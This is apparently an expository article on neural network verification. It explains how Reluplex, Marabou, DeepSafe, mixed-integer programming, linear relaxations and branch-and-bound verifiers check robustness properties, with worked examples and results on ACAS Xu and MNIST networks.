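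Bounds can also prove UNSAT. Suppose the query had required an output between 1.5 and 2. The same equations would then imply that h1, and hence z1, is at least 1.5. But z1 equals x, which is at most 1, so the lower bound of z1 would exceed its upper bound and no solution could exist.

Each tightening takes time, and simplex programs normally do it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found frequent tightening worthwhile in Reluplex, because removing a ReLU can remove a split and everything below it. Their program tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and went through all the equations once every few thousand pivots.

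Katz and colleagues also describe a riskier shortcut for ReLUs that are almost decided. If the lower bound of z is just below 0, say −0.0001, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any counterexample it then finds is genuine because it also satisfies all the original constraints. But an UNSAT answer applies only to the reduced problem, since there could still be a counterexample with z between −0.0001 and 0.

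### How far a split reaches

A split gives z a new bound of 0, which may tighten the bounds of ReLUs in other layers enough to determine their states. In experiments on the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined the states of the rest. In a network with 300 ReLUs, that is about 30 splits along one path of the search.

The results for individual properties fit this estimate. The longest chain of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for a property, ranged from 21 to 69 splits, or 7% to 23% of the ReLUs. Reluplex also skipped most of the possible branches within these depths. For example, one property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder is directly ahead and moving away. To prove it for 42 networks, Reluplex made 23,940 splits, an average of 570 per network. The longest chain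 averaged 21 splits, and a complete tree of that depth would have about two million splits.

These results all come from one family of networks with five inputs, so they do not show that a tenth of the ReLUs would be enough on an image classifier, where hundreds of inputs can vary at once. Katz and colleagues did not measure how much of the saving came from late splitting and how much from tighter bounds, and their comparison with other solvers cannot separate the two either. Reluplex solved all eight of the simple queries they also gave to Gurobi. The general SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Those SMT solvers had no direct support for ReLUs, and they also used exact arithmetic, which is much slower.

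### Going back after a contradiction

When a branch leads to a contradiction, the solver has to undo at least one split. The simplest method is to undo the latest one and try the other state of that ReLU. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) describes how the solver applies one of the two cases, stores the other, and swaps them if it reaches UNSAT.

However, the latest split may be unrelated to the contradiction. Katz and colleagues give an example with eight nested splits, in which the conflicting bounds follow from split 5 but are found only after split 8. If the solver went back one split at a time, it would try the other states at splits 8, 7 and 6 and reach the same contradiction each time. Reluplex instead uses back-jumping, in which it traces the conflicting bounds to the split that caused them and undoes splits 8, 7 and 6 at once.

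Back-jumping skips useless work below one split, but it does not prevent the same contradiction from arising in another part of the search. Conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in SAT solvers, prevents this by storing the combination of choices that caused the contradiction as a new constraint. In *DeepCDCL*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a neural network verifier around this technique, and Elsaleh and colleagues later used stored conflicts to carry information from one query to the next.

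### Why the answers are correct and the search ends

Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex rules are sound and complete. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas their program uses floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors.

A SAT answer is correct because the final assignment satisfies every constraint in the original query. Pivots rewrite the equations into equivalent ones, and updates keep the assignment consistent with them. Bounds can only become tighter, so an assignment within the final bounds is also within the original ones. Before Reluplex returns SAT, ReluSuccess checks that the assignment satisfies the bounds and all the ReLU pairs.

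Reluplex answers UNSAT only when every branch has ended in a contradiction, which cannot happen if the query has a solution. Tightening cannot exclude the solution, since each new bound follows from the equations and the earlier bounds. A split keeps it in at least one branch, because z is either at least 0 or at most 0 in the solution. Simplex cannot report a contradiction in that branch, because the solution satisfies all the linear constraints there.

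Completeness means that for every query, some sequence of steps leads to an answer. One such sequence splits on every ReLU at the start and then runs simplex on each of the resulting linear problems. Simplex can cycle forever with a poor choice of variables, but selection rules such as Bland's rule, which always picks the lowest-numbered eligible variable, prevent this. Running Reluplex this way is impractical on a large network, because n ReLUs could produce 2^n linear problems, but it is enough to prove completeness.

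The proof does not guarantee that every sequence of steps ends, and the loop with z2 shows that some do not. With the threshold on repairs, the search always ends. Between repairs, simplex needs only finitely many steps to restore the bounds or find a contradiction. The solver can repair each ReLU only a fixed number of times before splitting on it, after which the ReLU is linear in both branches. Since the network has finitely many ReLUs, the numbers of repairs and splits are also finite. Any fixed threshold gives this guarantee, and the choice of five affects only the speed.

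### From Reluplex to Marabou

Many of the same researchers developed Reluplex's successor, Marabou, which began as a complete rewrite. Reluplex used a modified version of GLPK, an open-source linear programming package, for its simplex steps, while Marabou has its own simplex engine. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), Marabou, unlike Reluplex, also accepts convolutional and pooling layers, which are common in image classifiers, and can divide the input region into parts and check them in parallel.

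*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of Marabou, much of which is new. Like Reluplex, it represents the query as linear constraints plus constraints, such as ReLUs, that become linear after a split. It postpones the splits and searches for an assignment that satisfies them all, but it no longer uses Reluplex's repair procedure by default to find that assignment.

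Reluplex's replacement is called DeepSoI, after the "sum of infeasibilities", a standard method in optimisation. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time and does not measure whether the assignment as a whole is improving. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total, partly through random choices, while keeping the assignment within a set of linear constraints that every correct solution satisfies. A total of 0 means that the assignment satisfies every ReLU. Wu and colleagues state that DeepSoI provably converges to a solution if one exists, and that it consistently outperformed the older procedure in experiments.

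Marabou 2.0 also uses the cost to choose where to split. It estimates how strongly each ReLU affects the total cost and splits on the one with the largest effect, whereas Reluplex splits on a ReLU after five repairs have failed to fix it.

Each split now takes less computation. Making a ReLU active means enforcing h = z, but if the solver adds that equation during the search, the simplex engine has to recompute its tableau from scratch. Marabou 2.0 avoids this by introducing a variable d = h − z, which can never be negative, for each ReLU before the search starts. Setting the upper bound of d to 0 makes the ReLU active, and setting the upper bound of h to 0 makes it inactive. Each split is then a change of bounds, which the solver can undo by restoring the old ones. In the developers' measurements, this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

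Marabou 2.0 also changes how bounds are tightened. Reluplex derives them from the equations in the tableau, without tracking which variables belong to which layer. Marabou 2.0 reconstructs the layers from the constraints and offers seven methods of calculating bounds through them. The default method bounds each node with linear functions instead of plain intervals. Marabou repeats the calculation each time the search reaches a new state, so each split can immediately tighten the bounds on other ReLUs.

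Several additions have no counterpart in Reluplex:

- Marabou 2.0 handles more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint, whereas the first version of Marabou handled only ReLUs and maximums.
- In parallel mode it divides the ranges of the inputs by default when the network has ten inputs or fewer, and splits on ReLUs when it has more.
- It can pass the whole query to Gurobi after simplifying it, because some queries that are slow for one solver are quick for the other.
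- It can output a proof certificate with an UNSAT answer, for a separate program to check.

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, allowing one processor core and one hour per query. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 megabytes to 57. The early version already calculated bounds layer by layer, so the comparison understates how much Marabou has changed from Reluplex. It also tests all the changes together, so it does not show how much DeepSoI contributed.

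### Convolutional networks

Reluplex was written for fully connected networks, in which every node receives input from all the nodes in the previous layer. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional and pooling layers. Convolutional layers apply the same small grid of weights to every patch of the image, and pooling layers shrink the result, for example by keeping only the largest of every four values. Fully connected layers then turn the output into scores.

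*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Reluplex to a network with convolutional and pooling layers without changing the solver. It runs an image through those layers and stores the resulting features. Reluplex then treats the remaining fully connected layers as a separate network, with the stored features as x0, and searches for a counterexample within δ of x0.

A counterexample found this way is a list of features, so Xu and colleagues work backwards to an image. To reverse the pooling, they lower any original value in a group that exceeds the group's new maximum. If a group contained 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the new maximum is 4, the group becomes 1, 1, 4 and 4. To reverse a convolutional layer, they solve linear constraints. Where the layer's output is positive, the weighted sum of the unknown pixels must equal it, and where the output is 0, the sum must be 0 or less. Pixel values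 must also lie between 0 and 1. If these constraints have no solution, no image could have produced the features, and they discard the counterexample as spurious.

One test used an MNIST classifier with 94.98% accuracy. For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.2 in the features alters the label. With changes of up to 0.3, the network could classify the image as a 5, and with changes of up to 0.5, as a 5 or an 8.

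δ limits the change in the features, not in the pixels, so these radii do not measure the local robustness of the whole network. A faint change to an image might move the features by more than 0.2, and the proof does not cover changes that large. A counterexample with features close to the original may also correspond to an image that looks quite different, and the reconstruction step does not keep the pixels close to the original ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructed images are very noisy, although a person can still recognise the digits. Turning a feature radius into a pixel radius would require a bound on how far a given change in the pixels can move the features, which the method does not calculate.

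The reversal of pooling also cannot raise a group's maximum, only lower it. If the counterexample needs a maximum of 7 in the group 1, 1, 5 and 6, no value exceeds 7, so the maximum stays at 6. The reconstructed image then does not produce the features that Reluplex found, and only running the full network on the image can show whether the label changes.

However, many of the images do fool the network, and Xu and colleagues used them to retrain it. They generated 200 for each of the digits 1, 3 and 6, added half of them to the training data and kept the other half for testing. The original network misclassified all of these test images. After retraining, the network classified 99.65% of them correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 94.98% to 94.89%.

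They then repeated the verification at δ = 0.6 for one image each of a 1, a 3 and a 6. The number of wrong labels the network could assign fell from five to two for the 1, and from two to none for the 3 and the 6. Three images are a small sample. Retraining can also change the scale of the features, so a radius of 0.6 may not represent the same amount of change before and after retraining.

Conv-Reluplex is therefore more useful for generating training images than for verifying convolutional networks. Marabou can prove properties about pixels directly by including the convolutional layers in the query and applying the limit δ to the pixels. It can encode these layers because a convolution is a weighted sum, and taking the largest of several values is a constraint that, like a ReLU, becomes linear after a split. However, every ReLU in the convolutional layers then becomes part of the search.

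## How does DeepSafe choose the regions to check?

Reluplex and Marabou both need someone to supply the point x0 and the radius δ. Katz and colleagues pointed out that a proof of local robustness at one point does not carry over to inputs outside its neighbourhood, and that someone has to decide for each point how large a change the network should withstand. A faster solver would not remove either weakness.

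The share of the input space that a set of points can cover depends on the number of inputs. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.1 under L∞, so each neighbourhood is a box 0.2 wide. Covering the input space of a network with 5 inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, takes 5^5 = 3,125 boxes. For an MNIST classifier, with 784 inputs, it takes 5^784, or about 10^548. Full coverage would also be undesirable, because some boxes would contain inputs that should have different labels.

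Katz and colleagues suggested drawing test points at random from a distribution that resembles the real inputs. They also suggested starting where the scores change most steeply, since a violation is most likely there. They left open how to choose points and radii automatically, but expected a solution to use the training data.

Gopinath and colleagues developed DeepSafe with two of the researchers behind Reluplex. It groups inputs with known labels into clusters and turns each cluster into a region with its own centre and radius. It then passes the regions to a separate solver to verify. The experiments used Reluplex, but any verifier that accepts the queries would work.

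### From labelled inputs to regions

DeepSafe starts from every input whose correct label is known, including the training, validation and test data. It groups them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that works as follows:

1. Pick k points at random as the centres of k clusters.
2. Assign every input to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the inputs assigned to it.
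4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no input changes cluster.

Ordinary k-means ignores labels, so a cluster can contain points with different labels. DeepSafe first runs k-means with k equal to the total number of labels. It then reruns k-means inside each mixed cluster, with k equal to the number of labels in that cluster, and repeats this until every cluster has only one label.

For example, suppose there are eight single-number inputs, where 0, 1, 3, 4, 20 and 22 have label A, and 8 and 10 have label B. With k = 2, k-means puts 20 and 22 in one cluster and the other six inputs in another. The cluster of six contains both labels, so DeepSafe splits it into {0, 1, 3, 4} and {8, 10}, which leaves every cluster with a single label.

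DeepSafe uses the centre of a cluster, called the centroid, as the centre of the region. It sets the radius r to the average distance of the cluster's inputs from the centroid rather than the distance to the farthest one, because inputs tend to be sparse that far out and the true label may change nearby. The cluster {0, 1, 3, 4} has its centroid at 2 and an average distance of 1.5, so its region runs from 0.5 to 3.5. The region for {8, 10} runs from 8 to 10. The true label changes somewhere between 4 and 8, and neither region extends into that gap. However, the smaller radius excludes the inputs 0 and 4, even though their labels are known.

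DeepSafe then ranks the clusters by density, which is the number of inputs divided by r. In the example, the density is about 2.7 for {0, 1, 3, 4} and 2 for each of the other clusters. DeepSafe ignores clusters with low density, because a few scattered inputs with the same label are weak evidence that the inputs between them have that label. A cluster with one input has a radius of 0, so it gives no region to check.

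Dividing by r instead of by volume favours large clusters. With five input variables, volume grows with the fifth power of the radius. A cluster of 1,000 inputs with r = 10 has a density of 100, while a cluster of 50 inputs with r = 1 has a density of 50, even though the smaller cluster has 5,000 times as many inputs per unit of volume.

The method does not need the network's weights until the solver runs. If the training data are unavailable, DeepSafe can cluster random inputs using the labels the network gives them, but a person has to check that those labels are right.

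### What the solver checks

For a cluster with centroid c, radius r and label l, DeepSafe assumes that

for every x: ‖x − c‖ ≤ r ⇒ the true label of x is l.

An input in the region counts as an error if the network gives it a label other than the cluster's. Unlike ordinary local robustness, this check takes the expected label from the data, so a network that misclassifies every image in a cluster would fail it.

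DeepSafe sends the solver one targeted query for each rival label, starting with the rival most likely to outscore l. It also calculates the smallest and largest value of each input within the cluster and adds these bounds to the query, which helps Reluplex avoid splits.

### Results on ACAS Xu

In their 2017 preprint, Gopinath and colleagues tested DeepSafe on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 2,662,704 inputs with known advisories. Clustering with the L2 distance produced 146 clusters with a single input and 7,100 larger ones, averaging about 375 inputs each. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

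| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| UNSAT for every rival advisory | 18 |
| UNSAT for some rivals, timeout for the others | 9 |
| Timeout for every rival | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These add up to 36, and the preprint does not account for the other four clusters. Gopinath and colleagues published a later version in 2018, and its abstract reports "many" safe regions without a count.

The 40 clusters are about 0.6% of the 7,100. They have the most data for their size, and a trained network is likely to do best on such clusters, so the proportion of safe clusters is probably higher among them than among the rest.

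Domain experts confirmed that the 18 regions were safe, but the counterexamples were harder to judge. The networks' developers said a counterexample was likely to be a real error if it had the same intruder heading and aircraft speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore checked two slices of each of the six clusters, letting only the distance and angle to the intruder vary within a slice.

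- The centroid slice fixed the heading and speeds at the centroid's values and kept the radius r.
- The other slice fixed them at the combination that occurs most often in the cluster. Because this slice can miss the centroid, its radius had to be smaller to stay inside the cluster. By Pythagoras' theorem it is √(r² − d²), where d is the distance between the two slices. With r = 5 and d = 3, for example, it would be 4.

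In four of the six clusters, at least one of the two slices contained a counterexample. In some of these cases, the network advised a strong left turn where a strong right turn was correct. In another, it advised a strong right turn where the correct advisory was "clear of conflict". The experts accepted the counterexamples as valid but considered them borderline or short-range cases of little importance.

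The extra checks did not prove the other two clusters safe. The original counterexamples are still inside those regions, and only the developers' criterion justifies disregarding them. The centroid slice also fits that criterion only loosely, because its heading and speeds are averages that may not match any input in the cluster.

### Results on MNIST

For MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues clustered the images with the L1 distance, because L2 measures similarity less well when a network has many inputs. The 60,000 images formed 3,029 clusters with a single image and 4,524 larger clusters, which averaged about 13 images each.

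Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest clusters, again for up to 12 hours each, and none was completely safe. In eight of them, Reluplex found a counterexample for every one of the nine rival labels. In the two densest, it found one for every rival except the label with the lowest score at the centroid. They converted the counterexamples to images and checked them by eye. Some showed a 1 that the network read as a 3, a 4 or an 8. The researchers were not surprised by the results, since MNIST networks are notoriously easy to fool.

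However, the changes in these counterexamples may be easy to see. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an L1 region with a radius of 10 includes images in which ten pixels have changed from black to white. The experiment therefore does not measure how the network responds to noise that a person would miss.

### How much the proofs cover

A solver cannot check the assumption that every input in a region has the same true label. If the assumption is false, the solver may report a counterexample that the network classifies correctly, or prove a region safe even though the network misclassifies some inputs in it. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge both risks and attribute the second to training data that do not represent the real inputs well enough.

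Giving every cluster a single label reduces these risks but does not remove them. A region extends equally far from its centroid in every direction, but the cluster's inputs may be spread out in only a few, so the region can overlap a neighbouring cluster with a different label. Using the average distance as the radius makes overlap less likely, but the algorithm doesn't check for it.

On ACAS Xu, Reluplex also checked a smaller region than DeepSafe selected. DeepSafe clustered the inputs by L2 distance, but Reluplex cannot express L2 distance, so the queries used L1 with the same radius. The preprint's justification is that the L1 distance is never greater than the L2 distance. The L1 distance is actually never smaller, but the conclusion still holds because the L1 region lies inside the L2 region of the same radius. Every counterexample is therefore inside the cluster's region, but an UNSAT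 answer rules out counterexamples in only part of it.

With five inputs, an L1 region of radius r has a volume of (2r)^5/5!, or about 0.27r^5, and an L2 region of the same radius has a volume of 8π²r^5/15, or about 5.26r^5. The proofs for the 18 safe clusters therefore cover only about 5% of the volume of each L2 region. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are partial and suggest using a solver that supports L2.

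Another solution would be to enlarge the L1 region until it contains the whole L2 region, which requires a radius of √5·r, or about 2.24r. An UNSAT result would then cover the whole cluster. But the solver would have to check a volume about 56 times as large, and any counterexample might lie outside the cluster.

The DeepSafe preprint also says the ACAS Xu network has eight hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each, or 2,400 in total, whereas Katz and colleagues give 300 ReLUs for the entire network. The larger figure is probably a mistake, since the network is one of the same 45 that Katz and colleagues describe.

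The preprint also gives the same query for both test cases, counting an input as a violation if another label scores at least as high as the expected one. But ACAS Xu networks choose the label with the lowest score, so under the printed inequality every correctly classified input would be a violation, and no region containing such an input could have been safe. The actual run must have reversed either the inequality or the scores.

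The DeepSafe experiments did not compare clusters with other regions of the same size. Any small region makes queries easier, so the results do not show how much the clustering itself helped.

### Boxes built from a lookup table

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues used labelled data to build boxes instead of balls. They studied ACAS sXu, a small-drone variant of the system. They trained 50 networks, each with 150 ReLUs, on an early prototype of its lookup table. The training inputs form a grid, and the table gives the correct advisory at each grid point.

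One way to cover the input space would be to check every grid point with a radius large enough to close the gaps between them. But each network has more than 810,000 training points, and the check should fail near the boundaries between advisories. Irfan and colleagues therefore combined neighbouring points in two steps:

1. Group adjacent grid points with the same advisory into clusters.
2. Divide each cluster into sets of points, adding a point to a set only if the smallest box around the enlarged set contains no points from outside the cluster.

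Each box ends at its outermost grid points, so the gap between two points with different advisories stays outside every box. Some gaps between points with the same advisory also stay outside, which leaves parts of the input space unchecked. The method produced about 76,000 boxes per network on average, less than a tenth of the number of training points.

The table describes the intruder's position by distance and angle, but the networks take two Cartesian coordinates, in which the boxes have curved edges. To turn the boxes into queries, Irfan and colleagues replaced the curved edges with straight lines just inside each box. As with DeepSafe's L1 regions, any counterexample is inside the intended region, but a proof leaves a little of it uncovered.

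The robust volume ratio replaces the yes-or-no verdict on a box with the share of the box that Marabou has proved safe. If Marabou finds a violation in the box, the algorithm divides it into four parts and checks each one. It keeps dividing the parts that fail until every side is down to 5% of that input's full range. If one of the four parts fails, and only one of its own four parts fails at the smallest size, the ratio is 15/16, or about 94%. The estimate is cautious because a part counts as unsafe even if it contains only one counterexample.

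Irfan and colleagues left out five networks whose training data always gave "clear of conflict". For the other 45, they sampled about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in total, and Marabou finished all of them. The median time was 3 seconds per box, but three boxes needed 96 parallel threads. Every network had counterexamples, though the median network was robust in 99.66% of the sampled volume. The mean was 97.68%, and one network reached only 67.03%.

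DeepSafe's run had left 12 of its 40 clusters without a complete answer. The two results are not directly comparable because the later networks had half as many ReLUs and Marabou is a newer solver. The later work also sampled boxes at random instead of limiting them to the densest data, so its percentages are better evidence about a whole network than DeepSafe's counts.

### Regions that need no labelled data

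Irfan and colleagues also checked whether the counterexamples could lead to a collision. They fixed the aircraft speeds and divided the entire remaining input space into 34.6 million cells. A verifier determined which advisories the network could give in each cell, and a model of the aircraft's motion determined which cells could come next. No cell needed an expected label, because the property concerned the distance between the aircraft rather than any single advisory. If the intruder flew straight and the drone turned at exactly the advised rate, the two aircraft stayed at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally once they had lost vertical separation. With turn rates off by up to 0.2 degrees per second, the analysis guaranteed only 475 feet, below the 500-foot threshold for a near collision.

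A cell grid works for a few input variables but not for an image. In *SafeDNN*, Pasareanu describes a method she developed with Gopinath and others that finds regions from the network's behaviour. All the inputs that put the ReLUs of the first few layers into the same states form a convex region, and a solver such as Reluplex can check whether the network gives them all the same label. The method starts with the states that a known input produces, then relaxes the requirement to match them to make the region larger.

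On ACAS Xu, this produced rules that an engineer can read. One rule gives "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away and the angle, heading and speeds have stated values or fall within stated ranges. Such a region needs no distance measure or radius, but its label comes from the network, so an expert still has to decide whether "clear of conflict" is the right advice there. DeepSafe takes that judgement from the labelled data instead.

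## How do other search-based verifiers answer the same query?

DeepSafe can pass its regions to Reluplex or any other solver that accepts the query. Other verifiers also look in the region for an x whose margin is zero or less, but they search over a grid of inputs, whole-number variables that record each ReLU's state, smaller and smaller parts of the region, or sets of pixels.

The example network with ReLUs h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is enough to compare most other search-based verifiers. Its margin is h1 − h2 − 0.05, and the network is robust at x0 = (0.6, 0.2) for every L∞ radius below 0.175.

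### A grid of inputs

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) made the search finite by checking selected points. Its tool, DLV, starts at x0 and moves in fixed steps, each raising or lowering some inputs by a set amount. It tries every sequence of steps that stays in the region and runs the network at each point it reaches. If the label never changes, DLV reports that the network is safe for that region and those steps.

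The search proves local robustness only if its steps are small enough. Huang and colleagues call a step minimal if no input in the box between its two endpoints has a label that differs from the labels of both endpoints. They prove that a search with minimal steps covers the whole region, but state that computing such steps is impractical.

In the example network with δ = 0.18, steps of 0.05 produce a grid of 49 points. A's smallest margin over B on the grid is 0.05, at (0.45, 0.35), so the search finds no violation. However, there is a violation at (0.42, 0.38), where A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.05. A grid with steps of 0.06 would have included that point.

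Digital images suit this search better, because each pixel has only 256 brightness levels and steps of one level reach every possible image. But if each of 784 pixels can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3^784, or about 10^374, images to check. DLV therefore varies only some of the inputs, by default those whose values are farthest from the average, and searches them in separate groups. Searching twenty inputs together takes on the order of 2^20 (about a million) checks, while searching them as ten pairs takes about 40. This saving depends on the assumption that the groups affect the label independently.

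DLV can continue the search in the hidden layers, where it replaces each step with a sequence of finer ones. Exact replacement produced steps so small that the search took too long, so Huang and colleagues used an approximate version. A violation found in a hidden layer also has to correspond to a real input. Conv-Reluplex has the same difficulty with its reconstructed images.

In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) classify the method as unsound because it can refute some false properties but cannot prove true ones.

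### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding that Katz and colleagues wrote for Gurobi was of this kind, with a 0-or-1 variable for the state of each ReLU and a very large constant M. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replaced M with the lower bound l and the upper bound u on the ReLU's input z. An unstable ReLU then becomes

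h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l(1 − b), with b either 0 or 1.

As in the earlier encoding, b = 1 makes the ReLU active and b = 0 makes it inactive. Only unstable ReLUs need a variable b.

To minimise the margin, the solver first allows every b to be any number from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The region is safe if the smallest margin in that program is positive. Otherwise, the solver picks a ReLU whose b is a fraction and solves the problem again with b = 0 and with b = 1.

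How long this search takes depends largely on how tight l and u are. Tjeng and colleagues tested this on an MNIST classifier trained for robustness, with an L∞ radius of 0.1. When they calculated the bounds for the neighbourhood of each image, the solver explored 1.91 cases per image on average, and at least half of the images needed no search. When they calculated the bounds once for all valid images, the average rose to about 650.

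Tight bounds take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues start with interval bounds and use linear programming only for the ReLUs that are still unstable. This cut the time spent on bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image without changing the number of cases. They also remove any rival label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score, because it cannot have the highest score.

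### The triangle relaxation

Allowing b to be a fraction loosens the ReLU constraint, and the encoding shows by how much. It limits h to at most u·b and at most z − l(1 − b). As b increases, the first limit rises and the second falls, because l is negative. The largest possible h is where they meet, at b = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this inequality describes a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), where the first coordinate is z and the second is h. The true ReLU follows the two lower edges, and the inequality gives the top edge. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced this triangle relaxation in a verifier called Planet. Every real run of the network satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the property is proved if the smallest margin they allow is positive. If that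 margin is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the point that produces it may not be a real run.

In the example with δ = 0.14, h1 is active and z2 lies between −0.48 and 0.08. Interval bounds put A's score at 0.12 or more and B's at 0.13 or less, so the margin could be as low as −0.01. The triangle allows h2 to reach 0.08 only where z2 does, since it requires

h2 ≤ 0.08(z2 + 0.48)/0.56 = (z2 + 0.48)/7.

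The worst input is now (0.46, 0.34). At that input, z2 is −0.2, so h2 is at most 0.04 and B scores at most 0.09, while A scores 0.12. The margin is at least 0.03, which proves robustness without a split. Bunel and colleagues describe Reluplex's relaxation as looser, with h ≤ u in place of the sloping line. In this example it would give a lower bound of −0.01 on the margin, the same as the intervals.

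| δ | Interval bound on the margin | Triangle bound | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

For a radius δ between 0.1 and 0.2, the triangle bound is 0.45 − 3δ, so it proves robustness up to a radius of 0.15. Interval bounds prove it up to 0.1375, and the true limit is 0.175.

### Passing linear bounds back through the layers

A verifier can use the triangle by giving all the constraints to a linear programming solver. Bound propagation gets a similar result with much less computation by keeping only one line above each unstable ReLU and one line below it. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line gives the constraint h ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

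*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes the backward form of the method, which works from the output to the input. To find a lower bound on the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLUs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive, and with its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the previous layer's equations for z, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
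4. Set each input with a positive coefficient to its smallest value and each input with a negative coefficient to its largest.

At δ = 0.14, the margin is h1 − h2 − 0.05. The active h1 becomes x1 − x2. Since h2 has a negative weight, its upper line replaces it, and the margin is at least

(6·x1 − 8·x2 + 0.17)/7.

The smallest value in the region is again 0.03, at x1 = 0.46 and x2 = 0.34. Unlike intervals, the substitution keeps the connection between the two ReLUs.

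In a deeper network, the lines for each ReLU depend on l and u, the lower and upper bounds on its input. The verifier computes these bounds by treating that input as the network's output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. CROWN and DeepPoly are two widely used versions of this method.

### Verifiers that stop after bounding

An incomplete verifier stops after calculating the bounds and returns "unknown" if they do not prove robustness. With only the triangle relaxation, it returns "unknown" in the example at every radius from 0.15 to just under 0.175, although the network is robust at those radii.

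Tighter relaxations leave fewer queries undecided. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 survey, points out that the triangle is not the tightest convex relaxation of a layer with several ReLUs, because it treats each ReLU separately, ignoring the dependencies between them. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) tightens the triangle by relating a ReLU's output to all the inputs of its weighted sum instead of to the sum alone. Describing this relaxation in full may take exponentially many inequalities, but an algorithm can find, in linear time, one that the current solution violates, so the verifier adds them only as needed. The tighter relaxation proved significantly more properties than similar methods, with a modest increase in computation.

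Complete verifiers also leave queries undecided when time runs out. Tjeng and colleagues note that a longer time limit lets a complete verifier decide more queries, whereas extra time doesn't help an incomplete verifier that has finished without an answer.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one by splitting the region wherever the bound is inconclusive. Bunel and colleagues showed that many earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and Planet, are special cases of it. The search keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original query, and repeats the following steps:

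1. **Bound.** Take a subproblem from the list and calculate a lower bound on its margin.
2. **Prune.** If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, because it cannot contain a violation.
3. **Test.** Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the subproblem. If the margin at any of them is zero or less, stop and return SAT with that input.
4. **Split.** If no violation turns up, divide the subproblem into two or more parts that together cover it, and add them to the list.

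If the list becomes empty, the answer is UNSAT.

At δ = 0.16, the triangle bound for the example is −0.03. The worst input under the relaxation is (0.44, 0.36), but its real margin is 0.03, so it is not a counterexample. The verifier therefore splits on h2. It prunes both resulting cases because their smallest margins, 0.03 and 0.23, are positive, and returns UNSAT.

Bunel and colleagues also describe a version that finds the exact smallest margin. The margin at any allowed input is an upper bound on that minimum, and the smallest lower bound among the remaining subproblems is a lower bound on it. The search discards every subproblem whose lower bound is above the upper bound on the minimum, and stops when the two bounds on the minimum almost meet. Verification can stop much earlier because it only requires the sign of the minimum.

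The order of the subproblems matters mainly when a violation exists. Bunel and colleagues take the subproblem with the lowest bound first, because it seems the most likely to contain a counterexample. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes Charon, which runs a gradient-based attack on each subproblem before attempting a proof. If the attack fails, Charon uses the input with the smallest margin the attack found to help choose where to split and which bounding method to use. It learns the rules for these choices in advance from training queries.

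### Splitting on ReLUs or on inputs

A split can fix the state of a ReLU or divide the range of an input. Splitting on ReLUs always leads to an answer if the bounding method fully accounts for the split constraints, because there are only finitely many linear cases. Input ranges can be divided indefinitely, and the search may never reach the exact point of a violation where two scores tie. Charon, which divides inputs, guarantees only that any counterexample it reports is within a chosen tolerance of being a real one.

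Dividing an input's range has the advantage of tightening the bounds in every layer. Fixing a ReLU as active or inactive does not directly tighten the bounds in earlier layers, and it can create cases that no input satisfies.

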